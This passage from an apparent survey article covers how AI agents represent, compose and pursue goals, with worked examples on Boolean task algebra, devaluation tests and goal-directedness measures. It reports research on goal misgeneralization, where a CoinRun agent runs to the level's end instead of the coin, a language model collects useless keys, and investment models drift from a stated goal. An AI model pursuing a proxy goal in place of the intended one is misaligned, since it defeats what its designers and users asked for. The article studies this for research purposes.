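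The compression experiments provide a more concrete reply. Written as tables, the compressible and incompressible reward functions look much the same, since each gives four figures a reward of 1 and four a reward of 0. A model that includes only these rewards predicts that people will learn the keys equally well in both cases, but they don't. A defender of the reward view can add a penalty for using working memory, much as Ho and colleagues add one for each obstacle. But to calculate that penalty, the model has to specify how the learner stores the goal, which the reward function alone doesn't determine.

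## Whether combining goals also combines behaviour

How an agent stores a goal also matters when it must pursue two goals at once. Anyone can join two goals with "and" in a formula, a program or a sentence, which is one of the main reasons researchers such as Davidson and colleagues favour structured goals. But the joined expression specifies only what counts as success. The agent still needs a policy, and the best policy for both goals together can be very different from the best policy for either one.

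### Two good routes and a bad average

Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that can reach one big cheese and two small ones, one blue and one pink. Goal A is to get the big cheese and the blue one, and goal B is to get the big cheese and the pink one. If the rat averages its best routes for A and B, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones.

This is easy to check on a 5 × 5 grid. The rat starts on (1, 3), the big cheese is on (5, 3), the blue one on (3, 5) and the pink one on (3, 1). The rat moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and the run ends when it reaches the big cheese.

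| Route | Moves | Steps | Cheeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A | 2 up, 4 right, 2 down | 8 | blue, big |
| Best for B | 2 down, 4 right, 2 up | 8 | pink, big |
| Average position at each step | wait 2, 4 right | 6 | big |
| Best for A and B | 2 up, 2 right, 4 down, 2 right, 2 up | 12 | blue, pink, big |

The averaged route fails both goals. Tossing a coin between the two good routes gets the rat one small cheese but never both. The joint route needs a leg from blue to pink, which neither original route contains. Combining the goals first and then working out what to do is therefore safer, but it requires planning or learning again for every combination. Ten simple goals give 1,013 ways to join two or more of them with "and".

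### A value for every ending

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) showed that an agent can sometimes skip this extra work by combining value functions instead of routes. For "A and B", it seems natural to score each move by the lower of its two values, since the move should be good for both goals.

This fails with ordinary value functions. Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.1, and arriving at the big cheese gives 2 if the rat has the small cheese its goal requires and −0.1 if it doesn't. The state includes which small cheeses the rat has. A rat that chooses moves by the lower of their two values walks to the middle square, (3, 3), where all four moves score 1.2. Whichever it takes, the best next move is back to the middle, so it keeps returning there. Each value function covers only the best way to achieve its own goal, which for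 A means ignoring the pink cheese, so neither function contains information about collecting both small cheeses.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues' extended value function, Q(s, g, a), has a separate value for each possible ending g. This is the total reward for taking action a in state s and then heading for g as well as possible, with a large penalty for ending the run anywhere else. The rules for combining goals are

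$$Q_{A \wedge B} = \min(Q_A, Q_B) \qquad Q_{A \vee B} = \max(Q_A, Q_B) \qquad Q_{\neg A} = Q_{\text{all}} + Q_{\text{none}} - Q_A$$

Here Q_all is for a task in which every ending pays 2, and Q_none is for one in which every ending pays −0.1. The agent applies the rules to each ending separately, and then takes the action with the highest value for any ending. From the rat's starting square, the values are:

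| Small cheeses on arrival | Steps | A | B | A and B | A or B | Not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Blue | 8 | 1.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Pink | 8 | −0.9 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Both | 12 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.3 |

For "A and B", the highest value is 0.8, so the rat takes the 12-step route without further learning. For "A or B", it takes one of the 8-step routes, and for "not A", it goes straight to the big cheese.

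Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the rules give the best policy if all the tasks share one environment, every action has a predictable result, and the tasks differ only in the reward for each ending. In a grid of four rooms, their agent learned one task for the top two rooms and one for the left two, and could then perform all 16 logical combinations of these tasks. In a simple video game, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could also collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

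Here, "and" requires a single ending that satisfies both goals. The cheese example works only because the state records which small cheeses the rat has. If the state is just a position, "be in the office" and "be in the post room" have no ending in common. The joint task then has no wanted ending, and the robot heads for whichever ending is nearest.

### What the algebra stores

Every value in the table is the penalty for walking plus a final reward of either 2 or −0.1. Each ending therefore has only two possible values, depending on whether it counts as success in the task. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that this holds for every task in the algebra when endings have two possible rewards and actions have predictable results. An agent therefore needs to learn only Q_all and Q_none. To combine goals,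 it combines sets of endings and looks up the matching values. Goal A is the set {blue, both}, goal B is {pink, both}, and "A and B" is the set of endings they share, {both}.

With 16 possible endings, the original method learns six value functions and the new one learns two. In the video game, the two methods reached similar final scores, but the new one needed less training in total to come close to its best. Learning the extra functions didn't improve the final policies in any of the environments Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tried.

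The result also makes the algebra less impressive as a way of producing new behaviour. A reviewer had already suspected this, writing in NeurIPS's published reviews of *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that combining tasks this way amounts to choosing subsets of the endings. The rat can follow the 12-step route at once only because it learned how to arrive with both small cheeses before anybody asked for "A and B". With ten small cheeses, it would have to learn 1,024 endings, one for each set it might be carrying. With the algebra, the agent doesn't have to learn each combination of endings, but it still has to learn to reach every ending.

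### A drink at random

Even joining goals with "or" can fail to combine behaviour when actions have random results. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove this with an example like a drinks machine. One button gives coffee, another gives tea, and each costs 0.5. A third costs 0.125 and gives one or the other at random. A drink the robot wants is worth 1, and any other drink is worth 0.

| Button | Robot wants coffee | Robot wants tea | Robot wants either |
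|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tea | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

The random button is best for "coffee or tea" but not for coffee or tea alone. The extended value functions lower its value further, because a robot whose goal is coffee receives the large penalty whenever it gets tea. Taking the higher of the two values therefore never selects the random button. With n drinks and a button for every set of them, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of acceptable drinks has a different best button, so no small collection of value functions can cover them all.

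This is a worst case. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested both methods with an agent that slipped in a random direction on some moves. Both scored close to the best possible when slips were rare. Scores fell further below the best as slips became more common, and the original method's scores fell further.

### "Lift" carries over but "not" doesn't

An agent that learns from instructions has to work out what "and" and "not" mean from examples. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to follow short commands in a simulated 3D room. The agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them, and it then lifted the others on command almost perfectly. In another test, it had to put objects on a bed or a tray when it had only ever lifted them before, and it did so with over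 90% accuracy.

The agent did much worse with negation. Each room contained two objects, and when told to find something that was "not a box", the agent had to go to the other object. Hill and colleagues used some objects in negative commands during training and kept others for the test.

| Objects in negative training commands | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
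| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

Guessing would score 50%, so after training on six objects the agent went to the object it should have avoided more often than not. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as something like a list of the other objects in its negative training commands. "Lift" is probably easier because lifting in this simulator hardly depends on an object's shape, so an agent that can find a new object can repeat a movement it already knows. With "not", the agent has to find an object that the command doesn't name.

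These agents were small networks from 2019. Newer agents can use a language model to interpret the command, but combining many requirements is still hard for them. Yang and colleagues found that models met stated requirements less often when a prompt contained more of them.

### 162 commands and 18 kinds of object

*Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate commands into the Boolean algebra. The agent has to pick up the right object in a grid world called BabyAI. There are 18 kinds of object (balls, boxes and keys in six colours) and 162 commands, such as "pick up a red object that is not a ball".

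The agent first practises for 19 million steps without any language and learns nine value functions, one for each type or colour. Each function has a meaningless name such as "Symbol_3". For each command, GPT-4 then proposes ten Boolean expressions made of these names, and the agent tries each expression in 100 runs. If an expression succeeds at least 92% of the time, it becomes available to GPT-4 as an example for translating later commands.

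After about 600,000 further steps, the agent succeeded 92% of the time, as often as an agent that had the correct expressions from the start. Networks that learned the commands directly reached about 80% after 21 million steps. Cohen and colleagues also trained agents on a random half of the commands. Their agent did about as well on the other half, while the comparison network did clearly worse. However, their system was no better than the networks that learned directly on the full set of commands when it used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4.

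The agent can handle "not" because it already knows every kind of object, so "not a ball" means the 12 kinds that are not balls. Cohen and colleagues trained only Q_none and Q_all and assembled the nine value functions from these, which illustrates Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's result. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can work out which objects a command allows, but weaker evidence that composition produces new behaviour, because the agent had practised reaching each kind of object separately. The direct networks had no such practice, which may account for part of the difference.

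Composition also depends on how good the original skills are. *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies* (2021) describes an earlier system that joined skills only with "and", and in which errors compounded when the skills were imperfect. In Cohen and colleagues' system, each of the nine skills succeeded 98% of the time.

### Never, and one thing after another

Cohen and colleagues suggest that composed policies could also follow commands like "Don't start the oven". But a run in BabyAI ends as soon as the agent picks something up, so "not" only restricts which object it picks up. A kitchen robot given the oven command has to leave the oven off throughout the task.

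León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2021), in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, trained agents on prohibitions that apply along the way. They wrote commands in a simple temporal logic, for example

$$-\text{grass}\;\,U\;(+\text{axe} \vee +\text{sword})$$

which means "avoid grass until you reach an axe or a sword". A symbolic module splits longer formulas into pieces like this one and tracks progress, and a neural network carries out one piece at a time. It receives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a step that breaks the rule and −0.05 for any other step. The plus signs add nothing to the meaning, but they make positive and negative commands the same length. León and colleagues say that this helps agents learn negation when the commands appear as pictures.

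One of their tests used commands such as "avoid orange lava", although the training commands had used "orange" and "lava" only in telling the agent to reach orange lava. Their network, in which one part processes the surroundings without access to the command, generalised better than standard designs. But they report average rewards, scaled so that the best run scores 100, and these don't show how often an agent obeyed a new prohibition. The agents also trained on at least 200,000 different tasks. Hill and colleagues' agent got better at "not" with more examples, so the amount of training may have mattered as much as the formulas.

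Skill Machines, a 2024 extension of the Boolean algebra that Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also tested, handles both sequences and prohibitions. A reward machine tracks which stage of the task the agent has reached, and for each stage the agent uses a Boolean combination of skills it has learned. Extra flags in the state record any broken rules. Once it has the skills, the agent can follow a new formula without further training. For example, it can deliver coffee and post in either order without breaking any decorations.

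Completing each stage of an errand as quickly as possible can make the whole errand take longer. Suppose one coffee machine is two steps from the robot and nine steps from the office, while another is four steps from the robot and three from the office. A robot that goes to the nearest machine and then to the office takes 11 steps, but using the other machine would take only 7. The best way to fetch coffee depends on where the coffee has to go next. Similarly, the rat's best route to the blue cheese and the big cheese changes if it also wants the pink cheese.

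Li and colleagues' robot arm avoids this problem in principle by learning each new task as a whole. This takes more training, but the arm can discover that a slower first stage makes the later stages quicker.

### Which combinations carry over

Combining goals does carry over to behaviour in some cases, but the conditions differ for each kind of combination.

| Combination | When existing skills are enough | What can go wrong |
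|---|---|---|
| Either-or | The agent can already reach each acceptable ending, and actions have predictable results | With random results, the best action may be one that is best for neither goal alone |
| Both at once | One ending satisfies both goals, and the agent has learned to reach it | Goals in different places have no shared ending unless the state records progress |
| In sequence | Something tracks the current stage, and the agent has a skill for each stage | The agent completes the sequence but may take a long way round |
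| Never | The state records broken rules, and the agent's skills take them into account | An agent may avoid a forbidden ending but still break the rule on the way |

The guarantee for "either-or" and "both at once" rests on a mathematical proof. For "in sequence" and "never", the evidence here comes mainly from experiments in small simulated worlds, where the designers had already listed the events the agent needed to track.

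## How to tell a goal the agent holds from a habit that fits it

A robot with the goal of delivering coffee and a robot that has only learned a series of moves ending with coffee in the office behave exactly alike until something in the building changes. Researchers disagree about what distinguishes the two.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a machine will do. We can calculate what its physical parts will do (the physical stance), rely on what its designer built it for (the design stance), or assume that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them (the intentional stance). With the intentional stance, we can predict that the coffee robot will arrive with a full cup even if we know nothing about its motors. On Dennett's view, if this is the best way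 to predict the robot's behaviour, the robot has the goal we ascribe to it.

Others require something inside the agent. Elliot and Fryer's definition includes a mental representation. The essay *On Goal-Models* describes a goal as the same kind of thing as an agent's model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. On this view, a robot could deliver coffee perfectly and still have no goal. To have one, it must contain a representation of coffee in the office that combines with its knowledge of the building to produce its movements.

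A standard objection to Dennett is that every system maximises something. A falling stone maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the exact path it takes and 0 to everything else. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) accept that any measure of goal-directedness has to exclude such cases. Dennett's defenders can reply that the stone's utility function only repeats a description of its path, so it doesn't help predict anything.

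### Making the food unattractive

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes outcome devaluation, an experiment psychologists use to test for goals in animals. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. The rat is then allowed to press the lever again, but no pellets arrive. If they did, the rat could learn from experience that pressing now produces something unpleasant, and even a pure habit would fade.

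After the pellets are spoiled, the rat should press less only if it knows that pressing produces pellets and takes into account what they are now worth to it. In this theory, a habit is a direct link between seeing the lever and pressing it, strengthened by past rewards. The link contains no information about pellets, so spoiling them does not weaken it.

In 1981, Adams and Dickinson ran a version with two kinds of pellet. Rats earned one kind by pressing and got the other whatever they did. The experimenters then spoiled the earned kind for one group and the free kind for another. According to *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019), the first group pressed less. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, since both groups had a food spoiled.

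After moderate training, rats pressed a lever less for a spoiled food than for one they still liked. After extensive training, they kept pressing for the spoiled food. Psychologists concluded that an action can begin as goal-directed and become a habit with repetition.

But repetition alone may not be enough to form a habit. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) trained rats on schedules where the number of presses determined when food arrived. The rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extended training, and their goal-directed control seemed to grow.

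### Trying to produce habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same shift in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, some for one day and others for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterwards, but the three-day group kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through longer training, twice using Tricomi's own task, and failed each time. In one experiment, students pressed a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, so the signal for that wrist no longer mattered. The group that trained longer was no more likely to keep pressing the pedal at that signal.

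Two later replications of Tricomi's study, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of training. But most participants in both groups kept pressing for the snack after eating their fill of it, and the researchers concluded that one day was enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that many participants still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it during the test, so they could have been collecting it for later.

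To check, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues made the devalued outcome cost participants money, so nobody had a reason to save it up. Among 107 students, extra training again had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation. A statistical analysis sorted the students into 71 who clearly adjusted their behaviour and 36 who adjusted less, though most of the 36 still adjusted somewhat. The group of 71 included 40 of the 52 students with extra training and 31 of the 55 without it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra training strengthened a habit.

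Students who adjusted less also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. The correlation between how much students adjusted and how differently they rated the two outcomes was only 0.32, so misunderstanding probably explains just part of the variation. The researchers found a similar link when they reanalysed the two snack replications.

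These results don't rule out habits in people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report trouble with the other standard test, in which pressing starts to prevent the reward. People may be good at overriding their habits when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same participants showed habits when they had to respond very quickly but not when they had longer to prepare.

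### What passing and failing mean

Passing the devaluation test is good evidence of a goal, because the animal's behaviour changed with the value of an outcome it could only anticipate. Failing is harder to interpret. The animal may have a habit, it may still want the outcome, or it may want something the experimenter hasn't thought of. A bored volunteer, for example, might press a key just to have something to do. De Wit and colleagues add that the test can't distinguish an unusually strong habit from weak goal-directed control, so when patients with compulsions fail it, either could be the cause.

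The same test works on machines. Two robots each deliver coffee in four moves and earn a reward of 1 on the last, with a discount factor of 0.9. One has stored a learned value for each move in each state. The other has a map and a reward function, and plans from scratch each time. Both value the first move at 0.9³, or about 0.73. The office then switches to tea, and a delivery of coffee is now worth −1.

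If someone lowers the value of coffee in the second robot's reward function, the robot calculates that the same route is now worth −0.73 and stays where it is. The first robot stores values only for moves, not for coffee, so it sets off as usual. It will change its behaviour only after some deliveries have earned the lower reward, and in a test without rewards it would never change. Although its designer wrote a reward function that includes coffee, the robot fails the test in the same way as an overtrained rat.

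A goal-conditioned policy falls between holding a goal and having a habit. It stops fetching coffee as soon as someone gives it a different target, but it can't detect on its own that the old target has lost its value.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn to pursue something other than what its designer rewarded. In the best-known example, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still went to the end. It was still good at getting through levels, but this no longer served the reward's purpose, which was to get the agent to the coin.

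The training reward couldn't have prevented this, because it fitted two goals equally well, as the coffee robot's rewards did before the machine moved. With the same random seed, a reward for reaching the end of the level would have produced the same network. So what the agent learns to pursue depends on other things, such as which features of the picture the network picks up most easily. Unlike more practice on the same levels, training on levels with the coin in other places can help, because the two goals earn different rewards there.

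Moving the coin shows that the agent wasn't pursuing it, but not that the agent's goal was to reach the end of the level. The agent might only have learned to keep running right and jump over obstacles. A researcher could tell these apart by building levels that end on the left.

Something similar happens in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. On grids where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. On these grids, 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

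On other grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would do so about half the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. Unlike the investment models that drifted from their stated goal, this model had received no messages urging it towards anything else.

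### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues quantify Dennett's idea by measuring how much better we can predict an agent's choices if we assume it pursues a given goal than if we assume it chooses at random. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.

To avoid assuming that the mouse is perfectly competent, they consider a whole family of predictions:

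$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

Here d is the mouse's move, s is the position of the cheese, U is the utility and β measures how reliably the mouse gets what it wants. When β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and when β is very large, it always goes to the cheese. The score uses the β that predicts best:

$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\big] - \log \tfrac{1}{2}$$

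MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is −0.50. Predicting by coin toss gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident.

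Multiplying the utilities by a constant does not change the score, and the score is zero for anything the agent can't affect. It is lower when a goal is easy. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world by enlarging the target area, which lowered the score of an optimal agent because more ways of behaving now succeeded. But when an algorithm searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target area and so looked like an agent that wanted only those squares.

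MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge two problems with the score. First, it depends on which outcomes the researcher measures. If the outcome is the agent's own actions, any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score, the same problem as with the falling stone. They therefore see little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. Second, the score covers only situations in which the agent has acted, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would get the same score on CoinRun's training levels. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals could be those that still predict behaviour after circumstances change, but leave this to future work.

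*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes a similar approach with a different calculation. It generates some sets of policies that are more goal-directed and others that are less so, then compares how likely the agent's policy is to appear in each.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The dependence on chosen outcomes gives this some support, but some attributions are still better than others. Once the coin moves, anyone who predicts that the CoinRun agent will go to it will be wrong, whatever they chose to measure.

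Poor performance is also hard to interpret, because an agent may hold a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues (2025) adjust for this by measuring goal-directedness relative to an agent's abilities, and find that goal-directedness differs from performance in language models.

### What a flexible agent must know

Dennett's critics want evidence from inside the agent, but behaviour can sometimes show what is inside. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its world works.

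Their simplest goals are to be in one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Goals may also specify actions. An agent may have to achieve several goals in order, or complete any one of several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of stages in its longest sequence, so "coffee machine, then office, then kitchen" has a depth of 3.

The world must have finitely many states, at least two actions and probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must see the whole state. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, which isn't true of the office if a robot can crush a plant that nobody can replace. The agent's chance of success on every goal of depth n or less must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

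Under these conditions, an observer who sees only how the agent responds to different goals can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one given state to another. The error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent with a maximum depth of 51. An agent with a failure rate of 50% needs a depth of 101 for the same bound. At a depth of 2, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.71, which is too large to be useful. The probabilities of rare events are also hard to recover, because the bound can be larger than the probability. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02.

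The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a coffee machine works 70% of the time. Before pressing the button 100 times, the robot must commit to one of two goals, getting at most k cups or getting more than k. A competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. The point where it switches, around 70, reveals the probability that the machine works.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of this method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

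Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that optimizes only for the next step, by contrast, need not contain a model of its world, even if it does so perfectly. We can't infer useful limits on any transition probability from its choices.

The theorem covers half of what the devaluation test checks for, knowledge of what actions lead to. It shows that the policy contains this information, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show whether the agent uses the information to plan. It also takes the goal as given, because the observer supplies each one. An agent with a perfect model of the building might do nothing until somebody asked it to. We can also learn little from the theorem about an agent with only one goal, like the one in CoinRun. Inferring an unknown goal from behaviour generally requires watching the agent in several environments, which is why moving the coin was informative.

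### Looking inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues looked for direct evidence of a goal inside GPT-OSS-20B. They first measured how often its moves on the grids were the best available. That share fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids, and from 100% on grids without internal walls to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as usually going right.

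They then trained probes, small classifiers used to read information from a network's internal activity, to predict whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The better probe was right about 70% of the time. Its best guesses at the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. Its predictions formed a blurred map that showed roughly where the goal was but missed many walls.

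This map offers a way to tell a mistaken belief from a missing goal. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the model's own map, the model may be pursuing the goal with bad information. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map. That figure probably overstates how often a bad map caused the mistake, because a map with the goal slightly out of place will make some wrong moves look right by chance, especially on open grids, where two of the four moves are often equally good.

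If the model acted on the decoded map, the map should also predict its moves better than the real grid does. It did slightly worse, with 82.5% of moves correct on the decoded map and about 87% on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing the probe to choose one square each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidates for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid, but allowing more candidates also makes the test easier to pass.

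Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves together. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time just before the model's written reasoning and 66.5% of the time after it, compared with 25% for guessing. It got the first five moves all right more often before the reasoning than after, but still only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The map also became harder to decode after the reasoning. The model seems to represent a rough route at first and then mainly the next step.

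A probe shows that information is present, which is unsurprising here because the model had just read a map with the goal marked on it. A model asked to count the walls on the same map might contain much the same information without having the goal of reaching the square. To test whether the model uses the information, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing every layer at the grid description is close to giving the model a different grid, so the experiment doesn't isolate a stored goal that guides the moves.

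## Which features of human goals are worth building in

An observer can often guess an agent's goal from what the agent does, even when nobody can find a stored goal inside it. People do this with one another constantly. Someone who sees a colleague walking towards the kitchen with an empty mug can guess why, and might mention that the coffee machine is broken. A robot that could make guesses like this would need fewer instructions.

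### Inferring a goal from behaviour

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) sets out the usual model of how people do this. The observer assumes that the other agent has a goal g, and starts with a prior probability P(g) for each possible goal. At every step, the agent updates its plan to suit the goal and the current state, then takes an action from that plan. The observer uses Bayes' theorem to reason backwards from the actions to the goal. Leaving out the changing plans, this gives

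$$P(g \mid s, a) \;\propto\; P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_{t-1}, g)$$

Suppose a robot watches someone in a corridor, with the coffee room to the left and the post room to the right. Based on past days, its model gives a 60% probability that the person wants coffee and 40% that they want post. Because people make mistakes, the model gives each step a probability of 0.8 of going towards the goal. After two steps to the left, coffee scores 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.384 and post scores 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016. Dividing coffee's score by the total of 0.4 gives it a probability of 96%.

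But the person might be on the way to water a plant outside the coffee room. If that goal isn't on the robot's list, the robot still assigns 96% to coffee. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* focuses on this problem, which arises whenever the set of possible goals is very large or infinite. It uses a bottom-up process to propose candidate goals, then filters them with Bayesian inference.

In 2025, Davidson and colleagues tested goal inference on goals that people had invented in a physics game. In each attempt, players chose a power and an angle, then launched a ball once in a level with bins, conveyor belts, magnets and portals. For each goal, they wrote a description, assigned points and recorded at least six attempts. One player gave 10 points for landing in the top bin, 5 for passing over the conveyors without hitting the portal, and −5 for hitting it. The researchers collected 394 goals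 and turned them into programs that produce rewards, like those for the bedroom games. This time a language model drafted each program, and the researchers checked and corrected it.

They used 354 of the goals for inference, leaving out those with too few attempts or with fewer than two attempts that scored anything. The game allows 100 levels of power and 360 angles, so there are only 36,000 possible shots. For each goal, the method simulates every shot, scores it with the goal's program and puts the scores on a common scale. It then blurs the scores slightly, so that a near miss gets some credit for being close to a good shot. If A_g(d) is the resulting score of shot d under goal g, the probability that a player with that goal takes the shot is

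$$P(d \mid g) = \frac{e^{A_g(d)/T}}{\sum_{d'} e^{A_g(d')/T}}$$

The researchers fitted T to the players' shots and got 1.243, so a shot that scores 3 units higher than another is about 11 times as probable. The method then picks the goal that makes the player's attempts, taken together, most probable.

To test the method, Davidson and colleagues drew 200 sets of goals for each set size from two to eight, in every version of every level, and checked whether it could match each goal in a set to its creator's shots. They plot the accuracies without giving exact percentages, but describe them as substantially above chance at every set size. Chance is 50% with two goals, 25% with four and 12.5% with eight. With four goals, accuracy varied between levels but was above chance in all of them.

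A single shot is weak evidence of a player's goal. For goals not used in the fitting, the average log probability of a player's shot was −9.61, compared with −10.49 for a random choice among the 36,000 possible shots. The method gave a typical shot only about 2.4 times the probability it would have by chance. Six shots together can be strong evidence, unless another goal makes the same shots likely.

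The test is also easier than real goal inference because the right answer is always among the options. The method doesn't search for new goals, and it treats all the options as equally likely beforehand. It assumes that players are trying for the best score, although someone demonstrating a game may also miss on purpose. Players scored lower on goals where a slight change of aim ruins the result (correlation −0.52), so someone watching them pursue such a goal sees many misses. The method also simulates every possible action, which works for a game with one decision per turn but not for a robot in a kitchen.

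Later systems don't need a fixed list of goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that earlier Bayesian methods typically consider a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. It instead uses a few demonstrations to infer open-ended Python programs, which can express subgoals, ordering conventions and physical constraints. *GIFT* (2026) uses language models to infer the intent behind demonstrations with a robot arm. In one real-world task, it inferred that a person wanted to pack art supplies, so it chose modelling clay from a set of objects that weren't in the demonstrations. Its choices matched people's preferences for new objects better than choices based on low-level visual features. However, a few demonstrations often can't show whether someone packing paintbrushes wants to pack art supplies or just whatever is nearest, and asking the person may be quicker.

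### Choosing what to learn next

An agent without an assigned goal must choose its own or do nothing. Colas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of built-in motivation for such agents. Knowledge-based motivation rewards an agent for encountering something new or surprising. Competence-based motivation rewards it for achieving goals it set itself. Colas and colleagues call agents with competence-based motivation autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal".

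Researchers often have autotelic agents choose goals by learning progress, which is how fast performance on a goal is changing. An agent that follows this signal avoids both goals it has mastered and goals it can't achieve, because its performance on them stays the same. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) argues that people also use latent learning progress, which is improvement that doesn't yet show in performance. For example, someone trying to open a combination lock fails every time until the last attempt, but each failure rules out one combination.

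To test the idea, they had 175 students play a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions and then tried to make it by picking two or four ingredients in order. Players received no money or course credit for succeeding. The measure of latent progress is

$$\text{LLP} = 1 - \frac{\text{sequences tried}}{\text{possible sequences}}$$

and it drops to 0 once the player has made the potion. Despite its name, a high value means that most of the search is still to come. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible sequences, so after nine different failures the value is 0.25, while ordinary learning progress is still 0.

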